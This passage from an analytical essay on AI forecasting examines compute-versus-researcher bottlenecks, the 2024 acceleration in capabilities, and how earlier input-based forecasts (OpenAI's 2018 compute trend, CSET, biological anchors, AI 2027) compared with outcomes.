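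The equation for AI includes the same effect through β. Ho and Whitfill assume that methods improved at a steady rate while OpenAI's inputs roughly tripled every year. On those figures, each unit of input produced about a third as much percentage improvement as the year before, so research productivity halved about every seven months. Productivity probably fell more slowly than this, because OpenAI also uses ideas from universities and other companies, whose inputs have grown less.

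To maintain the pace, a laboratory therefore has to increase its inputs by the same percentage every year. Adding the same number of people each year would not be enough.

A self-sustaining acceleration is possible even when research productivity is falling. Chip density grew about 35% a year while research effort grew about 7%, so each doubling of effort came with more than four doublings of density. That return stayed far above 1 even as ideas got harder to find. The corresponding return for language models is only 0.95, and it requires researchers and compute to double together.

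### Can researchers replace experiments?

The equation with fixed weights has another weakness. It lets labour make up for missing compute without limit, provided there is enough of it. A million researchers sharing one chip would, on paper, do very well. Economists use a more flexible formula:

F = [γE^ρ + (1 − γ)L^ρ]^(1/ρ)

Here F is effective research effort, E is experiment compute, L is labour and γ is the weight on compute. The parameter ρ equals (σ − 1)/σ, where σ is the elasticity of substitution. If σ is above 1, extra labour can replace compute. If σ is below 1, progress requires both inputs, so fixed compute caps it no matter how many researchers there are. If σ is exactly 1, the formula becomes the fixed-weight version.

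Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, tried to measure σ from how OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek divided their resources between compute and staff from 2014 to 2024. When compute becomes cheaper relative to staff, a firm that can replace staff with compute should shift strongly towards compute. The four firms did so, and the resulting estimate of σ was 2.58, which suggests that compute and researchers are good substitutes.

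For their second estimate, they changed only how they measured compute, replacing the quantity of calculation with the number of experiments a firm could run at close to the size of its largest models. The result was −0.10. The formula doesn't allow a negative value, but the estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero, and a value of zero would mean that extra researchers add nothing unless experiments increase too.

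The price of experiments explains the reversal. Compute became much cheaper relative to researchers' wages, and firms bought much more of it, as they would if it could replace researchers. But frontier models grew faster than compute got cheaper, so a frontier-size experiment became more expensive relative to a researcher. Firms still spent a growing share of their budgets on compute. When buyers spend a larger share on something whose relative price is rising, it is usually because they have no good substitute for it.

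Neither figure is reliable. Both rest on only 27 observations, one for each firm and year. Whitfill and Wu had no yearly data on research compute, so they set it at one third of training compute throughout. This assumption fixes the number of frontier-sized experiments and puts training compute on both sides of the second regression, which helps to produce a close fit. They acknowledge that this estimate could be badly wrong. The first estimate falls from 2.58 to 0.89, crossing the threshold, when the price of compute is calculated differently.

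Even a σ below 1 may leave a lot of room for acceleration. In a Forethought note on compute bottlenecks, Tom Davidson calculates how much faster methods could improve if a laboratory had unlimited labour but only today's compute. With equal weights on the two inputs, the limit is 0.5^(1/ρ) times today's rate.

| σ | ρ | Fastest possible progress, compared with today |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | −1 | 2× |
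| 0.71 | −0.4 | 6× |
| 0.83 | −0.2 | 32× |
| 0.91 | −0.1 | about 1,000× |

Epoch AI used an estimate of 0.7 for American manufacturing to suggest that an acceleration driven by software alone would soon fade. Davidson doubts that manufacturing is a good guide, because a factory with a fixed number of machines can't do much with more workers, but AI researchers can design better experiments, stop failing ones early and run smaller ones. He considers a ceiling below 10× implausible and thinks ρ is most likely between −0.2 and 0. By the same formula, the 0.89 from the adjusted regression would allow progress about 300 times faster than today, so compute would hardly be a bottleneck.

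He also points out that economists usually measure σ over short periods, during which the ratio of workers to machines changes by perhaps a factor of two. Given more time, firms reorganise around whichever input is plentiful. AI systems doing research might reorganise within days, and they could become cleverer as well as more numerous, which the economic estimates don't cover. In a survey he cites of eight AI researchers, the median guess was that progress would be six times faster if all of a company's researchers were as good as its best one.

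Davidson's strongest argument is that when methods become twice as efficient, a laboratory can run twice as many experiments at the same level of capability on the same chips. A sceptic can answer that only experiments near the size of frontier models count, and better methods don't increase the number of those. Davidson replies that for ten years training runs have grown much faster than the world's compute, so the world could run fewer of these large experiments, yet progress in methods did not slow.

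This history is weaker evidence than it looks. The leading laboratories took a growing share of the world's chips, so the number of large experiments each could run fell much less than the world total. Gundlach and colleagues' results give another reason for doubt, because if much of the measured progress came from using the same few ideas at larger scale, it could have stayed steady even while a lack of experiments held back new ideas.

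Evidence about where the best ideas came from also supports both sides. Josephson (2025), in *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities?*, finds that the largest advances took a lot of compute to develop and validate. A commenter on the LessWrong copy replied that researchers first found three of these advances, including the Transformer and mixture of experts, with about 10^19 FLOP each, roughly seven orders of magnitude below current frontier runs. Researchers can evidently find a good idea with little compute, but they need more to learn which of many promising ideas will still work in a large model. Epoch AI quotes Alex Paino, who worked on pre-training GPT-4.5, as saying that many improvements look good at small scale but not at large.

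Careful small experiments might reduce the compute needed. Gundlach and colleagues detected the Transformer's steeper scaling curve using less than 10^18 FLOP, though they already knew which design had won. If AI systems doing research could predict the results of large runs from small ones much better than people do, frontier-sized experiments would matter less. This seems the most promising way around a compute bottleneck.

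AI systems that do research also need chips to run. Cunningham and colleagues treat experiments, training and running AI researchers as separate uses of compute, any of which could become the bottleneck. With a fixed number of chips, a laboratory that runs more AI researchers has fewer left for their experiments. Unlimited labour with unchanged experiment compute is therefore impossible in practice, though it is a useful limiting case.

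The two camps give fairly similar probabilities. Davidson gives a 10% to 40% chance that effective compute could rise 100,000-fold within a year without new hardware. Epoch AI's post, which leans towards a strong bottleneck, gives about 15% for software progress of the same size. More recent work has not settled the matter. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) leaves compute bottlenecks to future research, and *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* calls the evidence on them mixed.

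### Capability and compute since 2024

AI progress sped up in 2024 while growth in the world's compute slowed, which should not happen if compute growth set the pace of progress. Sales of AI chips grew about 6× in 2023 and about 2.5× a year afterwards, so their logarithmic growth rate roughly halved. Ho and colleagues found that the scores behind the Epoch Capabilities Index began rising faster in April 2024. On the paper's original scale, the best score rose 0.35 units a year before then and 0.69 a year afterwards, or 1.95 times as fast. The distance between GPT-4 and GPT-5 would take about three years to cover at the earlier rate and about a year and a half at the later one.

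The acceleration itself is uncertain. The researchers tested their method on simulated data with no acceleration, and it still detected one 38% of the time on average. METR's time horizons also began to grow faster, but they are measured on many of the same models, so they are not fully independent evidence.

If the acceleration was real, it counts against forecasts that predict next year's capability from this year's chip sales, but it doesn't show that compute is unimportant. Chips take months to install and models take months to train, so the 2023 surge in chip sales may have contributed to the gains of 2024 and 2025. Chip sales also cover the whole world, while a few laboratories produced the best models, and OpenAI's compute grew faster than chip sales in both 2024 and 2025.

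The 2024 acceleration is not evidence that adding researchers speeds up progress either. The leading laboratories had been hiring quickly for years, and nothing suggests that their headcount growth suddenly doubled that year. Ho and colleagues think the most likely cause is the arrival of reasoning models, which set every new record after October 2024. One estimate equates the shift to reasoning with roughly a tenfold increase in pre-training compute on some benchmarks, though the models cost much more to run. A few researchers had a valuable idea, and laboratories then used a lot of compute to develop it, so the episode is consistent with progress coming from either researchers or compute.

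More data of this kind won't separate the effect of researchers from that of compute, because laboratories increase both at once. Ho and Whitfill propose randomly assigning researchers different compute budgets and comparing how many improvements they find. A laboratory could do this with its own staff, but checking whether the improvements also work at the frontier would take a frontier training run, which only a few companies can afford.

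## How earlier forecasts from inputs have fared

A forecast from inputs can go wrong because the forecaster misjudges how fast compute or algorithms will grow, or because they predict that growth correctly but misjudge what AI systems will be able to do as a result. Four forecasts are specific enough to check, and three of them date from before ChatGPT, when few people expected today's spending.

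### OpenAI's doubling every 3.4 months

OpenAI's *AI and compute* (May 2018) reported that the compute used in the largest training runs had doubled every 3.4 months since 2012, or grown about 11.5× a year. DeepMind's AlphaGo Zero, from late 2017, had used more than 300,000 times as much compute as AlexNet. Doubling every two years, the traditional pace of computer chips, would have given only a sevenfold increase over the same period. OpenAI did not predict how long the trend would last, but said that while it continued, people should prepare for systems far beyond those of 2018.

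By 2020, the compute used in the largest training runs was no longer doubling every 3.4 months. GPT-3, released that year, used about 600,000 times as much compute as AlexNet (Lohn and Musser, *AI and Compute*, 2022). That was only twice as much as AlphaGo Zero had used two and a half years earlier, whereas the trend would have meant about 500 times as much. If the trend had continued until Grok 4 came out in July 2025, the largest run would have used roughly 50,000 times as much compute as Grok 4 did.

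Growth slowed less than this comparison suggests. OpenAI had data on only 15 systems, and the last of them, AlphaGo Zero, was exceptionally large for its time, which raised the measured growth rate. Between AlexNet and GPT-3, compute doubled about every 4.8 months, close to the rate since 2020.

Compute grew more slowly than the trend, but OpenAI's expectation about capability still came true, since today's systems are far beyond those of 2018. However, OpenAI gave no rate of improvement, so almost any visible progress would have fitted its expectation.

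### CSET's three limits

Within two months of the estimate that compute was growing 11.5× a year, Carey (2018) warned in *Interpreting AI compute trends* that such growth would soon become unaffordable. In January 2022, Andrew Lohn and Micah Musser of CSET gave three reasons for a slowdown: training was expensive, AI chips were in limited supply, and very large models were hard to train across many processors at once. Their executive summary says that the slowdown "may have already begun".

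Earlier forecasts were right that training compute could not keep doubling every 3.4 months. If it had done so from GPT-3 onwards, the largest training run at the end of 2025 would have taken about 2.6 × 10^29 FLOP. That run would have needed about 20 million H100-equivalents for six months, which is nearly every AI chip sold up to then, and OpenAI had only 1.7 million.

However, none of the three limits prevented compute from continuing to grow at a slower rate. The largest known run of 2025 used about 1,700 times as much compute as GPT-3.

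- **Cost.** OpenAI's spending on compute has grown to tens of billions of dollars a year, yet a single run can be a small part of the bill. A comment on *Takeoff speeds update crunch time* cites an Epoch AI estimate that GPT-4.5 cost about $400 million to train, or roughly 6% of OpenAI's compute spending in 2024.
- **Chips.** The supply was limited in 2022, but buyers with more money persuaded manufacturers to expand it, most quickly in 2023.
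- **Engineering.** By 2024 Meta could train one model on 16,000 chips at once.

CSET's *Summary of Scaling AI* was less successful. It reports that demand for the largest models seemed to be slowing and that compute was growing more slowly in the early 2020s. The claim about compute was correct relative to OpenAI's trend. The claim about demand was a poor guide to the rest of the decade, because demand was strong once customers could use large models as chatbots and coding agents.

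People who now expect a slowdown after 2027 also point to cost and the supply of chips. CSET's experience shows that even a real shortage can be a bad basis for predicting when a slowdown will come, if customers' spending is growing fast enough to relieve the shortage. It doesn't refute the current forecasts, though, because the amounts of money involved are far larger today.

Lohn and Musser attributed a significant part of AI's breakthroughs to growing compute. The years since 2020 test that claim only weakly, because compute kept growing. Progress continued with compute growing 5× a year instead of 11.5×, so it did not require the faster rate, but nobody has yet seen what happens when growth nearly stops.

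### Biological anchors

Ajeya Cotra, who now works at METR, tried to calculate a date for artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do virtually any mental work as well as a person. In her 2020 report on "biological anchors", AGI becomes possible when

S × P × A ≥ R

where S is the money a developer will spend on one training run, P the number of FLOP a dollar buys, A the gain from better algorithms since 2020, and R the training compute AGI would need with the algorithms of 2020. The left side is effective compute. It grows every year, so the forecast date is the year in which it reaches R.

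Nobody knew how much computation it would take to train an AGI, so Cotra took a weighted average of several guesses based on biology. For some, she started from the computing power of the human brain and varied how far ahead an AI would have to plan, from seconds to years. For another, she estimated all the computation that animals' brains had performed during evolution. The guesses spanned many orders of magnitude, and the median date for AGI was in the early 2050s.

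The date forecast for AGI depends heavily on how fast effective compute grows. If AGI needed twelve orders of magnitude more effective compute than the models of 2020, reaching that level would take about 22 years at growth of 3.6× a year and less than 12 years at 10.7×.

Astral Codex Ten's *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* compares those two rates. The first is what Cotra and Tom Davidson, who extended her model in 2023, expected, and the second is what Epoch AI's data show. Both forecasters came close on spending and on the price of computing. They did not account for training runs getting longer, which added some growth. Their largest error was in algorithms, which they expected to improve by 30% a year (1.3×), while the later estimate is 3× a year. On a logarithmic scale, this error accounts for about three quarters of the shortfall.

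Cotra's main source on algorithmic progress was a 2020 paper by Danny Hernandez and Tom Brown of OpenAI. They retrained six image-recognition models from 2012 to 2019 and recorded how much compute each needed to match AlexNet. The latest needed 44 times less compute than AlexNet, so the requirement had halved about every 16 months, a gain of 1.7× a year. Cotra lowered this figure because researchers could optimise directly for a narrow task with a clear benchmark, which nobody could yet do for AGI. Her reasoning was sensible, but 1.7× was already too low. Matching AlexNet had become an easy task with little room left for improvement, and later research found much faster gains on harder tasks.

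She had said that she spent less time on algorithms than on any other input. The blogger Nostalgebraist called this a weakness at the time, but only in passing while criticising her reliance on cheaper chips. Marius Hobbhahn of Apollo Research, an AI safety organisation, later objected that her forecast was too confident because it treated algorithmic progress and falling prices as fixed numbers instead of uncertain ones. Her model gave less than a 10% chance to dates as early as those many forecasters now consider most likely.

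The actual rate of algorithmic progress is also known only from estimates. Published figures range from 1.5× a year to far above 3×, and much of the measured gain may depend on developers using more compute. Even 1.5× is higher than Cotra's figure, so it is fairly clear that her forecast was too low, but not by how much.

Faster inputs also explain only part of the change in the forecast. Davidson's model originally gave a date of about 2040 for full automation of the economy. John Crox checked the model in 2025, and Astral Codex Ten reports that it gives 2030 for AGI with Epoch AI's numbers. Crox's post, *Takeoff speeds update crunch time*, describes two separate changes to the model.

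| Change to Davidson's model | Date of full automation |
|---|---|
| None | about 2040 |
| Faster growth in compute and algorithms | late 2034 |
| Lower estimate of the compute needed | 2032 |
| Both | late 2028 |

Crox settled on a date of about 2030 after allowing for slower growth in compute later in the decade. He had reduced the requirement from 10^36 to 2 × 10^32 FLOP of effective compute, which moved the date more than the faster growth in inputs did. He reduced it because he judged that the AI systems of 2024 could already automate about 2.5% of the tasks in AI research, a percentage he guessed from a few benchmarks and interviews.

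This supports the complaint in *Contra Alexander's Half-Defence of Bio Anchors* that estimating the compute AGI needs was the hard part and that Cotra got it seriously wrong. Scott Alexander, who writes Astral Codex Ten, thinks her anchors match how far AI seems to have come and how far it has left to go. Neither side can prove its view before someone builds AGI, and a revised model's agreement with current opinion is not a test of the model.

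Cotra's framework has done better on the more modest question of how progress would happen. She assumed that it would be smooth and would come mainly from more effective compute, while Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early writer on AI risk, expected a change of method that no such measure could capture. As of early 2026, Alexander saw no change that large, though he counts the reasoning models that arrived in 2024 as a visible bend in the trend. Yudkowsky had also argued that AGI would come sooner than Cotra's date, whether through existing methods or new ones, and most forecasters have since moved toward earlier dates.

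Cotra has also revised her forecast, moving her median to 2040 in 2022. By November 2026, according to Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026), she thought some evidence "naively implies" extreme superintelligence within a year. That describes what the evidence would mean if taken at face value, so it is not a new median.

### AI 2027

*AI 2027*, a scenario that Kokotajlo, Lifland and three co-authors published in April 2025, forecast compute and capability together. It predicted that the world's stock of AI chips would grow tenfold between March 2025 and December 2027, to 100 million H100-equivalents. In the scenario, a fictional company, OpenBrain, is building data centres in late 2025 that can train a model with 10^28 FLOP, about 20 times the amount used for Grok 4. AI systems then automate coding and take over AI research during 2027.

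A scenario is hard to grade because its writers must choose one path even when they consider many possible. Lifland said on AXRP's *Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (2026) that he and his coauthors wanted AI 2027 to be as plausible as its level of detail allowed, and that its timeline was close to Kokotajlo's median when they began writing.

In February 2026, the AI Futures Project graded its own predictions for 2025 from the AI 2027 scenario. For each quantity, it estimated how fast reality had moved compared with the scenario, with 1× meaning on pace and 0.5× meaning half as fast. *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (2026) gives an overall pace of about 65% of the scenario's.

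The world's compute was growing on schedule. Tenfold growth by December 2027 implies a stock of about 19 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025, and Epoch AI has counted 20.2 million sold by then. The largest training run may have been behind schedule. The graders' best guess was that no company had used substantially more training compute than GPT-4.5, released in February 2025, although enough hardware was arriving for a larger run. The New Carlisle site, as it stood in March 2026, could have completed 10^28 FLOP in about eight months.

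The scenario's forecasts of capability had more mixed results. It predicted that the best score on SWE-bench Verified would rise from 72% to 85% by mid-2025, but the best score reached only 74.5%. METR's time horizons at 80% success advanced at 1.04 times the pace implied by the scenario's model, but at only 0.66 times the pace of the published trajectory, which contained an error. OpenAI's annualised revenue reached about $20 billion, slightly above the predicted $18 billion.

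The overall figure depends on how much weight the compute predictions get. Seven of the 15 predictions were about compute, and counting every prediction equally raises the average pace to 75% and the median to 84%. The graders preferred to average by category because most of their uncertainty is about what capability a given amount of compute will produce. Their own figures show that they forecast compute more accurately than its effects.

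In August, Lifland and colleagues raised their estimate of the overall pace to between 70% and 90%. They had dropped the benchmark predictions for mid-2025 and the compute predictions for late 2025 from the calculation, so the increase alone doesn't show that progress had sped up. They still thought the scenario's figure of 12% for China's share of the world's compute was reasonable, but China had not merged its AI projects as the scenario described.

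The hardest prediction to grade was how much AI speeds up AI research. In February, this was far behind schedule, with a pace of 17%. One of the graders explained in a discussion on Second Thoughts that the figure was so low mostly because they had revised their estimate of the level at the start of the scenario. In November, after METR's assessment of Anthropic, Lifland and colleagues calculated that the acceleration due to AI was five months ahead of the scenario. Some of that swing reflects real progress, but a score that can change so much within nine months is not yet reliable. The records of real work at OpenAI that Naam cites, however, fall short of both the scenario and METR's trend.

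### Forecast and outcome for each input

The table covers only inputs, with current growth rates as the outcome where the forecasters gave no date.

| Forecast | Input | What the forecasters expected | Outcome | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, 2018 | Largest training runs | 11.5× a year, if the trend continued | about 5× a year since 2020 | far too high |
| Lohn and Musser, 2022 | Largest training runs | growth at OpenAI's rate would soon end | growth continued at about 5× a year | right about the old rate |
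| Lohn and Musser, 2022 | Money, chips and engineering | each would slow growth | all three expanded quickly | real limits, but looser than expected |
| Biological anchors, 2020 | Spending on a training run | not far from the outcome | about 2.5× a year | close |
| Biological anchors, 2020 | Computing per dollar | not far from the outcome | 1.35× to 1.6× a year | close |
| Biological anchors, 2020 | Length of training runs | left out | added about 1.5× a year | missed |
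| Biological anchors, 2020 | Algorithms | 1.3× a year | about 3× a year, very uncertain | too low |
| *AI 2027*, 2025 | World stock of AI chips | about 19 million H100-equivalents by the end of 2025 | 20.2 million sold | on pace |
| *AI 2027*, 2025 | Largest training run | data centres for 10^28 FLOP under construction in late 2025 | largest known run 5 × 10^26 FLOP | probably behind |

The forecasters did best on quantities that companies plan and pay for in advance, such as chips and data centres. They did worst on algorithms, which companies can't order in advance, and on the size of the largest training run, which depends on how a company chooses to use its hardware.

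### Forecasts that did not start from inputs

Forecasters who predict results directly have also made large errors. The Forecasting Research Institute, which surveys experts and people with strong forecasting records, concluded in 2026 that its median expert had probably underestimated AI progress. Cotra's 2020 report erred in the same direction, but her method of adding up inputs made it possible to find the cause. A panel's median date doesn't show whether its members expected too little compute, too little from each FLOP, or something else.

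The errors ran in both directions. In a survey about AI progress in 2025, participants expected the best score on SWE-bench Verified to reach 88% by the end of the year, but it reached 81%. They also underestimated the combined revenue of the leading AI companies by a factor of about two. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* advises against changing one's views much on the basis of the benchmark overestimates. It also found that participants who expected human-level AI before 2030 tended to predict higher scores. Some people who expect human-level AI later may accept that benchmark progress is fast but doubt that it means much, so a wrong benchmark forecast need not count against their longer timelines.

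The State of AI Report, an annual review of the field, has a longer published record, counting 33 of its 69 predictions from 2018 to 2025 as correct, 13 as partly correct and 23 as wrong. Most were predictions about whether an event would happen within a year, so the 48% success rate can't be compared with an error in a growth rate. The success rate also depends on how difficult the predictions were, since easier ones would have raised it while being less informative.

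Short-range forecasts of capability can also be hard to grade. *Hurtling through 2026* (2026) revisits ten predictions from January 2026, including one that no AI would get a paper into a top mathematics journal that year. Its author had decided that AI had already disproved this prediction, but found on closer inspection that the case was ambiguous.

There is no good evidence that forecasts from inputs are more or less accurate overall than surveys. Many survey respondents probably consider compute too, which makes the two approaches even harder to compare.

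### How much four forecasts can show

Four forecasts are a small sample, and they are not independent. Davidson's model, set out in *What a compute-centric framework says about AI takeoff*, builds on Cotra's. *Contra Alexander's Half-Defence* says that Kokotajlo has praised Cotra's model and allegedly based *AI 2027* on it, replacing the biological anchors with his own estimate of the compute needed. A fault in the shared approach could affect all three forecasts.

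The periods also overlap. Almost all the evidence comes from the years since 2020, and most of the spending came after GPT-4. If investors had lost interest in 2023, CSET's warnings would look right and Cotra's spending forecast would look too high. Several of the verdicts in the table therefore depend on a single boom, which is little evidence of how such forecasts do in a downturn.

Some of the people judging these forecasts have a stake in the result. The AI Futures Project graded its own scenario, and Alexander, who defends much of Cotra's method, co-wrote *AI 2027*. They have published their misses in detail, which makes their work easier to check, but choices about which predictions to drop and how to average the rest can change the score by 20 percentage points or more.

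Secrecy is the most serious problem for recent years. The AI Futures Project says its uncertainty about the size of the largest training run is extremely wide, and the record of 5 × 10^26 FLOP in the table could be badly out of date. Evidence on the effects of inputs is no easier to check, as Anthropic's redactions to METR's assessment showed. Forecasters can count chips from sales figures and satellite photographs, but they increasingly have to rely on developers' own accounts of how the chips were used.
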